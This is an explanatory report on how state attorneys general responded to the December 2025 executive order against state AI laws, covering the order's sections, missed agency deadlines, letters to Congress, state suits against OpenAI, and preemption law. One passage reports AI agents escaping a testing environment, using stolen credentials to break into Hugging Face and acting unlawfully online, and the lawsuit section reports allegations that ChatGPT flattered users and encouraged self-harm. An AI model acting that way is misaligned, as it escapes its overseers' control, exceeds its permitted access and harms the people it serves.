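# How State Attorneys General Responded to the 2025 Executive Order Against State AI Laws

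## What did the order direct, and how much of it has been carried out?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025 to curb state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). He told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states whose AI laws it considers "onerous". Both instructions affect the work of state attorneys general, the chief legal officers who enforce their states' consumer laws, defend their statutes and can sue the federal government. Voters in 43 states elect their attorney general, so most do not owe the job to a governor. Some also enforce federal laws when the federal government declines to, as Noll (2026) described for antitrust in *State Attorneys General Can Enforce Federal Laws the Executive Branch Won’t*.

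An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can direct how they use powers they already hold under the Constitution or a statute, but it cannot strike down a state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law or regulation preempts, or displaces, a state law that conflicts with it or that enters a field the federal law occupies. Executive orders "do not do that on their own", according to the law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), another law firm's note published a week after the signing, said that state AI laws stayed enforceable unless a court or Congress acted.

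Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws in 2025. That summer, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a moratorium on them to the budget bill, but the Senate voted it down 99–1 (Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF 2026). Later in the year, Republican leaders tried to use the annual defence authorisation bill, but gave up in early December for lack of support. Trump signed the order days later.

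### The order, section by section

The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with Trump's reasons for issuing it. He argued that state-by-state regulation produces a patchwork of 50 regimes, which is hardest on start-ups, and that state laws increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias within models". He also argued that some states regulate beyond their own borders and so intrude on interstate commerce. His example of bias was Colorado's 2024 AI law, which targets algorithmic discrimination, where an automated system treats or affects protected groups unequally. He complained that a developer might have to make a model give false answers to comply. He said the country was in a race with foreign adversaries and presented the order as a stopgap to hold back the worst state laws until Congress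 sets a national standard.

The signed order singles out only one state law, Colorado's. A draft that leaked in November 2025 had also criticised by name California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Removing that criticism may not help California much, since the signed order still targets some disclosure laws, and the lawyers at Manatt expected the Justice Department to look at SB 53 anyway. The White House also added some exceptions, discussed below. The wording of the threat to broadband money is almost unchanged, judging by the draft text in a news story reposted on longform.social.

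Section 3 gave the US Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force. Its "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the federal policy, which section 2 defines as sustaining American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The Task Force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It could also challenge any law that is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment".

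Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify onerous laws that conflict with the federal policy, along with laws to refer to the Task Force. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. It could also list state laws that promote AI innovation.

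In section 5, Trump told Commerce to issue a policy notice, also by 11 March, that would make states with listed AI laws ineligible for some money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal grant programme for high-speed internet. The notice would cover non-deployment funds, which are for uses other than building networks. About $21 billion remains after the states' plans for building networks, and the administration credits its changes to the programme for the saving. The condition applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and that extent is disputed.

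Every federal agency also had to review its discretionary grants and determine whether it could attach a similar condition. Under this part of section 5, an agency might require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if the state already had one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant ran. On paper, this reaches much further than BEAD, because it covers any agency's discretionary grants and can apply to a law that the Task Force has challenged even if Commerce never lists it.

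The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, one that would preempt conflicting state laws. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, until 11 March to issue a policy statement. The statement had to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

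Finally, section 8 directed two White House advisers to draft a proposal to Congress for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. The proposal could not ask Congress to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The White House could add other topics to these exceptions.

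The exceptions in section 8 limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress. Sections 3 to 7 don't repeat them, so the Task Force may sue over a state's child-safety law for chatbots, and Commerce may list that law and withhold BEAD money because of it. ZwillGen's note therefore overstated the exceptions when it described child safety protections as "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts". A state attorney general cannot rely on section 8 to defend such a law. The state also could not sue to enforce the exceptions because, under a standard clause in section 9, the order creates no rights against the federal government.

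### What the agencies had delivered by December 2026

Much of the plan depended on Commerce's evaluation. Without it, there is no list of states to exclude from BEAD money, and the FCC's deadline falls 90 days after Commerce publishes it. The Task Force was the main exception because it could sue without waiting for a list.

| Instruction | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force (section 3) | 10 January 2026 | In being since 9 January; now to become part of a larger task force |
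| Commerce evaluation (section 4) | 11 March 2026 | No reliable report of publication |
| BEAD notice on state AI laws (section 5) | 11 March 2026 | States still waiting at the end of September |
| Review of other grants (section 5) | No date | No duty to publish the results |
| FCC proceeding (section 6) | 90 days after the Commerce evaluation | Clock apparently not started |
| FTC policy statement (section 7) | 11 March 2026 | Proposal of 1 July; no sign of a final version |
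| Proposal to Congress (section 8) | No date | Four-page framework, March 2026 |

The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline. Pam Bondi, then US Attorney General, created the Task Force a day early in a one-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026). She made the US Attorney General or a designee its chair and the Associate Attorney General its vice chair. Its members would come from the department's senior offices, including the Solicitor General's, and from its Civil Division. In April the department joined a lawsuit that X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado.

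The Task Force's present standing is less clear. A memo of 13 October 2026 from Todd Blanche, now US Attorney General, provides for a new Super Intelligence Task Force to absorb it, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). (Trump had told agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents.) The new body will target foreign states, criminal gangs and fraudsters who use AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that it will coordinate civil as well as criminal enforcement and that the Associate Attorney General is one of its two leaders. The job of suing states therefore formally continues under some of the same officials, but it no longer has its own unit.

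It is hard to tell from outside whether Blanche means to use that power. The new task force's corporate guidance of 3 December covers how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI, and the press release announcing it does not mention state AI laws (Department of Justice, 2026). In September Blanche told reporters that he did not think regulating AI was the Justice Department's role, according to Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026). Neither fact is strong evidence of a retreat, because the department is unlikely to announce lawsuits in advance and an official who does not want to regulate AI may still be willing to sue states that do.

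In February, two House Republicans advised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the evaluation, raising Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (2026). The RAISE Act covers developers of the most advanced models. Six weeks after the deadline for the evaluation, Commerce had neither published it nor answered questions about it, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

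Sources conflict on whether Commerce has published its evaluation. An entry in AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* (2026) says the evaluation was published on the day it was due, with a list of onerous laws. But the same entry says the FTC's policy statement came out that day too, and the FTC did not release even a proposal until July. The wiki seems to have recorded the deadlines as events. In the latest direct statement on the point, Jung wrote for WLF on 22 June that Commerce had yet to publish the evaluation and that the FCC was left waiting as a result. No reliable report of publication has followed, and the BEAD guidance that depends on the evaluation had still not appeared in the autumn, so the evaluation very likely remained unpublished in December.

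The BEAD notice has been delayed repeatedly. On 6 March Arielle Roth, who leads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the programme, postponed it to review comments and hear again from state broadband officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On 30 June she promised a House subcommittee guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). A notice issued around the start of September dealt with extending networks to more locations. The NTIA left non-deployment spending to separate guidance, according to StateScoop, and Neenan (2026) reported on 4 September, in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, that this guidance was not coming soon. States were still waiting at the end of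 the month, when senators pressed the agency on the delay, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

No state appears to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law. But the delay hurts states regardless of their AI policy, because those with no AI law have been waiting for the same guidance as Colorado.

The FTC got further, but it was late. In April its spokesman promised Axios a statement "very soon". On 1 July the commission released a nine-page proposal, approved 2–0, that targets Colorado's revised AI law, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Comments closed on 31 July, and the tracker in Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists no final version. The proposal does not fulfill Trump's order, which directed the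 FTC to issue a statement.

In the administration's defence, the assignments were hard and the timetable was short. Axios noted that officials had to devise new policies that would survive in court, and a White House official promised more progress in the months ahead. The White House was also intervening with legislators in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked, which was quicker and required no agency. Even so, the states as a group were regulating AI more and more six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

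### The proposal to Congress

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which is closer to a list of priorities than to a bill. In it, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Jung, in the WLF commentary, read the framework as a sensible change of strategy. A statute could displace many state laws at once, whereas a lawsuit can deal with only one at a time.

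Several bills were in play by June, and they differed a good deal in how much they would take from the states:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that would preempt any state law in conflict with its provisions.
- Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed to make a federal AI standards centre the focus of national policy. Jung's view was that agencies could then fill the field and displace state law by implication.
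- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state regulation of how companies develop AI models, but only for three years, and would leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft met quick resistance, even though it had a time limit and a sponsor from each party. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it as a basis for talks, and its co-chair, North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee, denounced every effort to preempt the states. The AI company Anthropic wanted any preemption to be read narrowly, with doubts resolved in the states' favour. Jung concluded that Congress was gridlocked.

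Democrats then won control of Congress in November 2026. Any of these bills still pending when the old Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under Democratic leaders. A federal standard is still possible, since Cantwell and Trahan both support one, but a broad preemption law of the kind Trump asked for is now much less likely. Such proposals struggled even under Republican control, and all but one of the senators voting opposed Cruz's moratorium.

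## What did state attorneys general say, and did any of them sue?

No state attorney general appears to have sued over the order itself by early December 2026. Several condemned it, and Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, had threatened in advance to sue over it. But Trump left most of the work to agencies that then missed their deadlines, so states had little to challenge. Meanwhile, state attorneys general of both parties pursued AI companies under ordinary consumer protection law.

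### The letters of 2025

Most state attorneys general had opposed preemption well before Trump signed the executive order. On 16 May 2025, 40 of them wrote to Congress, urging it to reject the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that a House committee had put into the budget bill. (This count and the later ones include the District of Columbia and some territories.) Weiser led the letter with his counterparts from Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs* (2025). They argued that the moratorium would remove state protections without replacing them, leaving AI unregulated at every level.

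When the proposal returned in the autumn, attached to the defence bill, 36 attorneys general signed a second letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General sent to congressional leaders on 25 November. They cited existing state laws against deepfakes, deception of voters, rent-setting by algorithm and spam calls. They said they would work with Congress on federal rules but opposed a blanket ban on state laws. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, led the coalition with colleagues from Utah, New Hampshire and New York. In *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025), his office credited the May coalition with defeating the first moratorium. That may overstate the coalition's role, since the 99–1 vote suggests the moratorium had many other opponents.

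Weiser did not sign the November letter but wrote to Congress separately the same day, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*. He agreed that a broad moratorium without federal rules would be a mistake, but he was much more open to preemption than his colleagues. He wrote that the best federal framework would "in most areas, preempt state authority" and leave state attorneys general to enforce uniform national standards. He also accepted part of Trump's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. As an example of a burdensome cost, he cited one that Colorado's own law puts on businesses that use AI in hiring, and he had asked the legislature to revise that law.

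He objected to the leaked draft order's threat to Colorado's federal money. He called it "unlawful and unconstitutional" coercion and wrote that if the administration adopted the draft, "we will again turn to the courts".

Weiser could consistently think Colorado's law was flawed and hold that only the legislature or Congress may change it. But the law was awkward to fight over, because the official who had to defend it had publicly said it needed work.

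### Replies to the signed order

After Trump signed the order, state attorneys general issued statements that varied in how far they committed anyone to act. The North Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Statement on AI Executive Order* (2025) criticized the order but did not mention a lawsuit. Jackson said Trump "gets the sequence backward" by trying to block state protections now in the hope that Congress will act later. He granted that overregulation has risks too, and ended by saying, "Let's see Congress actually pass a national AI framework, then let's talk."

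The New York and New Jersey attorneys general, Letitia James and Matthew Platkin, both Democrats, spoke a few hours before the signing at a press briefing organised by The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition. Platkin said no industry in the country's history had received the protections that "these AI oligarchs are seeking", according to Smart Cities Dive. The outlet also reported that both offices planned to oppose the order, though this falls short of a threat to sue. James had already told the press in November that every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI rules, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

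Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, said the state would "respond as appropriate" (Northey and Clark, 2025, *Trump goes to war with states over AI*). The next day he told reporters in Sacramento that it was too early to decide on legal action.

Only Weiser had explicitly threatened to sue, and his threat was about a draft of the order. KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025) reports that he said after the signing that Colorado would challenge the order in court, but the words it quotes come from his November letter. A week later he was still threatening to sue, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order*, though he preferred fixing Colorado's law to repealing it. He did not sue, even though the signed order kept the draft's threat to broadband money, which arguably met his condition for suing. He also had a political reason to follow through,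 because he was running for governor, as Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI framework order* (2026) noted.

Some of the boldest statements came from people who could not sue on their state's behalf. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reports that Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, promised that "we will see them in court" if the administration tried to enforce the order. Attorney General Bonta decides when California sues.

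### Why they waited

Bonta's office had sued the administration 49 times that year, but he was cautious about suing over the order. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* quotes him as saying "we don't sue until there's action that we can take". He added that this point sometimes comes when a president issues an order and sometimes comes later.

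His remark reflects a constitutional rule that federal courts may decide only actual cases and controversies. To have standing to sue, a state must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused, and that a court could remedy. The dispute must also be ripe, which means it cannot depend on future events that may never occur.

The Supreme Court applied both requirements to a similar presidential instruction in *Trump v. New York* (2020). Trump had told the Commerce Secretary to supply figures that would let him leave unauthorised immigrants out of the count used to divide House seats. New York and other states sued before anyone knew how many people the department could identify, and the Court dismissed the case as premature.

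The AI order is open to the same objection. Before a state loses broadband money because of an AI law, Commerce has to list the law, the NTIA has to issue its notice, and an official has to deny the state the money. None of this seems to have happened yet. Trump also limited the condition to what federal law allows, so government lawyers could argue that an unlawful denial might never happen.

A state probably could not show that it had already been harmed by pointing to the delay in its non-deployment funds or its legislators' hesitation over new AI bills. Every state's funds were delayed, so it would be hard to blame the delay on the AI condition. And because the legislators chose to hesitate, a court may not count their hesitation as an injury that the federal government caused.

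Some other orders give states something to challenge immediately. States sued over Trump's January 2025 order on birthright citizenship the day after he signed it. The order directed agencies to stop recognising some newborns as citizens, starting 30 days after he signed it.

Many observers had expected the AI order to reach court quickly. Hari Osofsky, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Northey and Clark that she expected Justice Department lawsuits and state countersuits "in the coming weeks". She was thinking of an April 2025 order against state climate policies, after which the department sued Vermont, New York, Hawaii and Michigan. The law firm Kelley Drye was more cautious, predicting in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that states would litigate if the Task Force targeted them or an agency claimed the power to preempt their laws.

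There is fairly good evidence that nobody sued over the order, though it consists only of the absence of any report of a suit. *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, written by another law firm, Cohen Seglias, some time after early June 2026, reviews what state attorneys general had done to protect their authority over AI. It covers the letters and the fights in Congress but mentions no lawsuit over the order. The Progressive State Leaders Committee tracks state attorneys general's litigation with the Trump administration in *Ongoing court cases and litigation*. The ten newest cases there run from 30 September to 31 October 2026, and none concerns the order. A state's suit against a presidential order on AI would also have been big news, and no such news has appeared.

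Those ten cases also give a good idea of what would lead the states to sue. One coalition sued to stop the administration from impounding $810 million that Congress had appropriated. Another sued to reverse the Labor Department's termination of $45 million for unemployment insurance systems. California sued because a federal agency was overriding its law on propane cylinder waste. In all three cases, federal officials had acted against particular funds or a particular law, not just announced a policy. If Commerce refuses a state BEAD money over an AI law, a lawsuit will very likely follow soon.

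The administration went to court first, joining X.AI's case against Colorado in April. Weiser was then defending his state's law rather than challenging the order, and he agreed not to enforce the law.

### How the parties divided

The letters to Congress are the best record of where state attorneys general stood, though only the last of them postdates the order.

| Letter | Signatories | States among them | Republicans | Main request |
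|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | 40 | 37 | 15 | Drop the ten-year moratorium |
| 25 November 2025 | 36 | 32 | 11 | Keep a ban on state AI laws out of federal legislation |
| 24 September 2026 | 26 | 24 | 1 | Regulate AI federally without preempting the states |

The 11 Republicans who signed in November came from Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah. Twenty-two Democrats and three independents from the territories also signed, by Cohen Seglias' count. Eighteen states did not sign (the firm gives the number as 17 but lists 18). Eight were in the South: Texas, Florida, Georgia, Alabama, Arkansas, Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia. Another six were on or near the Great Plains (Oklahoma, Nebraska, Iowa, Missouri and the two Dakotas), and the other four were Colorado, Wyoming, Montana and Alaska. Colorado's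 Weiser was the only Democrat who did not sign. The other 17 states had Republican attorneys general, so most Republicans did not sign.

Republican support had also slipped since May. The attorneys general of Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia signed the first letter but not the second, and only Idaho's did the reverse. By November the draft order had leaked and preemption was clearly the president's policy, which may have made some Republicans less willing to sign, though this is a guess from the timing. Not signing did not always mean agreeing with Trump, since Arkansas's Tim Griffin had praised the removal of the moratorium.

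No state attorney general seems to have defended the order in public. The 11 Republicans who asked Congress not to block state laws did so two weeks before Trump signed the order, so their request doesn't show that they opposed it. Six days after the signing, nearly two dozen state attorneys general, including two Republicans, told the FCC not to preempt state AI laws, according to Kelley Drye, but they were answering a notice the commission had issued in September. The prominent Republican criticism came from governors, especially Ron DeSantis of Florida, who wrote that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation.

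When President Biden issued an AI order, Utah's then attorney general, Sean Reyes, led 20 states in protest and said that the administration "cannot simply bypass congressional authority", according to the Utah Attorney General. Few Republican attorneys general raised this objection against Trump. One explanation is loyalty, and another is that most of them had little at stake, since only California, Colorado, Texas and Utah had passed AI-specific governance laws when Trump signed his order, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *State Enforcement in the Wake of Trump Executive Order*.

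### The letter of September 2026

By autumn 2026, state attorneys general had a new concern about AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their own agents had reached the open web and acted unlawfully. On 24 September, 26 signatories asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

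They asked for expert federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent "harmful superintelligence". They also insisted that any federal scheme not preempt state laws and that it let state officials enforce the federal protections. Like Trump, they wanted national rules, but as a minimum that states could add to.

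The state offices count 26 signatories to the letter, while ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) gives 23 states plus the District of Columbia and American Samoa, for a total of 25. The ABC headline leaves out New York. The article's own list names 23 states "in addition to New York", which makes 24 states and brings the total to 26.

Colorado's signature is surprising because Weiser had told Congress ten months earlier that the ideal law would preempt the states in most areas, and the letter demanded no preemption at all. He may have changed his mind after a year of fighting the administration, or he may have accepted a position he disliked for the sake of a joint letter.

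Only one Republican, Oklahoma's, signed the later letter, down from 11 on the earlier one, but the two letters asked for different things. A Republican could easily oppose preemption and still be unwilling to support a treaty-like effort to slow AI down. Republicans who did not sign could still be concerned about the breach. Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday, for example, joined a 15-state coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

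### Suing AI companies without an AI law

Three weeks later, on 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Four of the eight states (Iowa, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) had signed none of the three letters to Congress.

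The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. They say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Their legal claim is that OpenAI violated each state's consumer protection law by telling consumers the product was safe and not adequately disclosing the risks it knew about. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models are shown to be aligned with human values.

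OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The October suits followed a year of similar work. Two days before Trump signed the order, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that flatter or mislead their users. Early in 2026, Kentucky brought a chatbot case. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described it as a template whose theories other states could adapt to their own statutes. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. It also alleged public nuisance and breach of a duty of care. Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After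 Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reported that James served OpenAI with a subpoena the same month for a coalition of 42 states. Kentucky and Florida had joined neither 2025 letter, so a state attorney general's silence on preemption was a poor guide to whether the state would sue an AI company.

The administration would find it hard to block these suits because the order targets state AI laws, while statutes against deceptive selling apply to all kinds of products. Commerce would struggle to describe such a statute as an onerous AI law, and a Task Force that challenged one would be threatening the basic tool of every state attorney general, including Trump's allies. Discussing Florida's case in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the privacy group EPIC made the general point that no law has an exemption for AI. Suits like these can also bring in money. Meta had agreed to an $18 billion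 settlement over children's safety before the OpenAI suits, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

General consumer law cannot do everything an AI statute can, though. It mostly applies after someone has been hurt or misled, and the state has to prove the harm or deception. It does not impose routine duties like SB 53's requirement to publish safety practices. The remedies may also be more vulnerable to federal preemption than the statutes behind them. If a judge ordered OpenAI to change what ChatGPT tells people, the company could argue that federal law displaces that order even though the consumer statute is valid.

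Trump's complaint about a patchwork also has some support here, since eight state courts could each give OpenAI different instructions, none of them written by a legislature.

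## Can the federal government override state AI laws or withhold money without Congress?

The administration probably cannot do either on the scale Trump wanted. Congress could displace most state AI laws with a statute, and it could have put AI conditions on broadband money when it created BEAD. It has done neither, so the administration has to rely on the Constitution or on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Preemption by the FCC looks like the weakest of the order's legal theories. The threat to grants worries states most, because a state could go without the money for years even if it eventually won in court.

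A court would also have to accept the preemption argument. A company can raise it when a state sues, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, or sue first if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. The Justice Department can support the company or sue the state directly. Judges usually let the federal government sue to protect federal law, but Ropes & Gray thought they might examine its standing more closely here because Trump acknowledged in the order that no national AI standard exists.

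### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce too much?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that this also limits what states can do, even when Congress has passed no law. This limit is known as the dormant commerce clause. A state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses will almost always fail. A law that treats all businesses alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, mainly to protect the reputation of Arizona growers, even though the company already had a packing plant just over the border in California.

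New York's RAISE Act is a good test because opponents of state AI laws often cite it. It requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026). Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

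The Act passes the discrimination test easily, since it doesn't favour New York developers over Californian ones. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* reached the same conclusion about all the significant state AI laws.

A more serious complaint is that New York is in effect regulating the whole country. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, made this case in its September 2025 paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. The paper argues that recent state AI proposals impose out-of-state costs that substantially outweigh their in-state benefits.

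The Supreme Court rejected part of this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, including pigs raised in other states. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The Court still rejected the challenge, and it refused to adopt a general rule against state laws that in practice control business in other states.

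Ropes & Gray expected states to add that AI companies can change what they offer in one state without changing it elsewhere. This argument is stronger for a law about what a chatbot tells its users than for the RAISE Act, because a developer can't confine a risk assessment to New York. An out-of-state developer could still choose not to offer its model in New York, much as a pork producer could stop selling to California.

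The remaining test, *Pike*, starts with the size of the burden. Cooley noted that California's SB 53 allows 15 days for incident reports and that such differences between states add to the cost of compliance. But a company can meet both New York's and California's deadlines by reporting to each state within 72 hours. The extra work also looks modest for companies that already assess their models for catastrophic risks.

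The best precedent for the federal side may be *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck couldn't legally drive through both states without changing them. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law even though it favoured nobody. *Bibb* would be a good comparison if two states ordered developers to build the same model in incompatible ways, but different reporting deadlines are much less of an obstacle. In *Ross* the Court described its rulings of this kind as mostly about transport, such as trucks and trains, so a judge might not extend them to AI.

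Courts also weigh a law's local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that laws like the RAISE Act are unlikely to make residents much safer. Bullock (2025), writing for the research institute LawAI, replied in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that this is a policy judgment with which New York's legislature disagreed. He pointed out that the Court in *Pike* had distinguished Arizona's packing rule from safety laws, where it had long accepted local regulation. He thought it unlikely that any federal court would override New York's judgment.

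a16z's later article, *The Evidence Gap*, arguably helps New York. It explains that *Pike* requires evidence about costs and benefits, and it asks the government to produce more of that evidence and help judges interpret it. Because the challenger has to prove that a burden is clearly excessive, a lack of evidence favours the state.

Bullock is probably right about the RAISE Act, although he made *Ross* sound more favourable to states than it is. Six of the nine justices kept the *Pike* test for laws that don't discriminate, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Amy Coney Barrett, one of those five, still voted against the producers because she thought a court couldn't weigh their costs against benefits of such a different kind. A challenger with better evidence of costs, suing over a state law with smaller benefits, could do better than the pork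 producers.

Supporters of preemption also make broader arguments for stricter court review of state AI laws. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is tied much more closely to interstate commerce than the products of the farming and industrial eras. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation warns that states can expand their power in ways Congress has little capacity to notice and correct. The Supreme Court could adopt these arguments one day, but trial judges have to apply *Ross* as it stands.

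### What can the FCC preempt?

A federal agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it power.

The FCC had started looking for such a power before Trump signed the order. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into state and local obstacles to building communications networks. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC preempt state rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service, or have that effect. As part of the inquiry, the FCC asked whether state limits on AI might do this as AI plays a bigger role in communications.

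Twenty-three state attorneys general filed a comment urging the FCC not to preempt state AI laws. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* lists 21 Democrats and two Republicans, who were from Tennessee and Utah. The Democrats represented eight Western states (Washington, Oregon, California, Nevada, Arizona, New Mexico, Colorado and Hawaii), every New England state except New Hampshire, three Midwestern states (Wisconsin, Minnesota and Illinois), and New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina and the District of Columbia. New York did not sign, though a federal disclosure standard could displace its RAISE Act.

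The comment probably dates from 17 December 2025, six days after the signing. Data Privacy and Security Insider and Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) both give that date. The law firm Duane Morris gives 19 December, but that must be too late because California had announced the comment on 18 December.

The state attorneys general argued that AI covers a wide range of information services, which Congress has not given the FCC power to regulate. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that they also considered the FCC's question too vague to support a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The state laws at issue dealt with matters like deepfakes, scams and the use of AI to set rents. The attorneys general wrote that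 none was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks". They asked the FCC not to act before Congress had decided.

*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) supports their argument. The FCC had given up most of its power over broadband providers by classifying broadband as an information service, then tried to stop states from regulating those providers. A federal appeals court held that the FCC couldn't impose a blanket ban on state rules in an area it had no authority to regulate.

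Section 253 could still apply to some AI laws. If a state barred telephone companies from using AI to route calls, for example, the FCC could plausibly find that the ban stopped them from providing service. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such ban. Bullock also knew of no statute that would let the FCC impose the national disclosure standard Trump wanted on AI developers. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quoted, called the attempt to use the Communications Act this way a "Quixotic exercise in futility".

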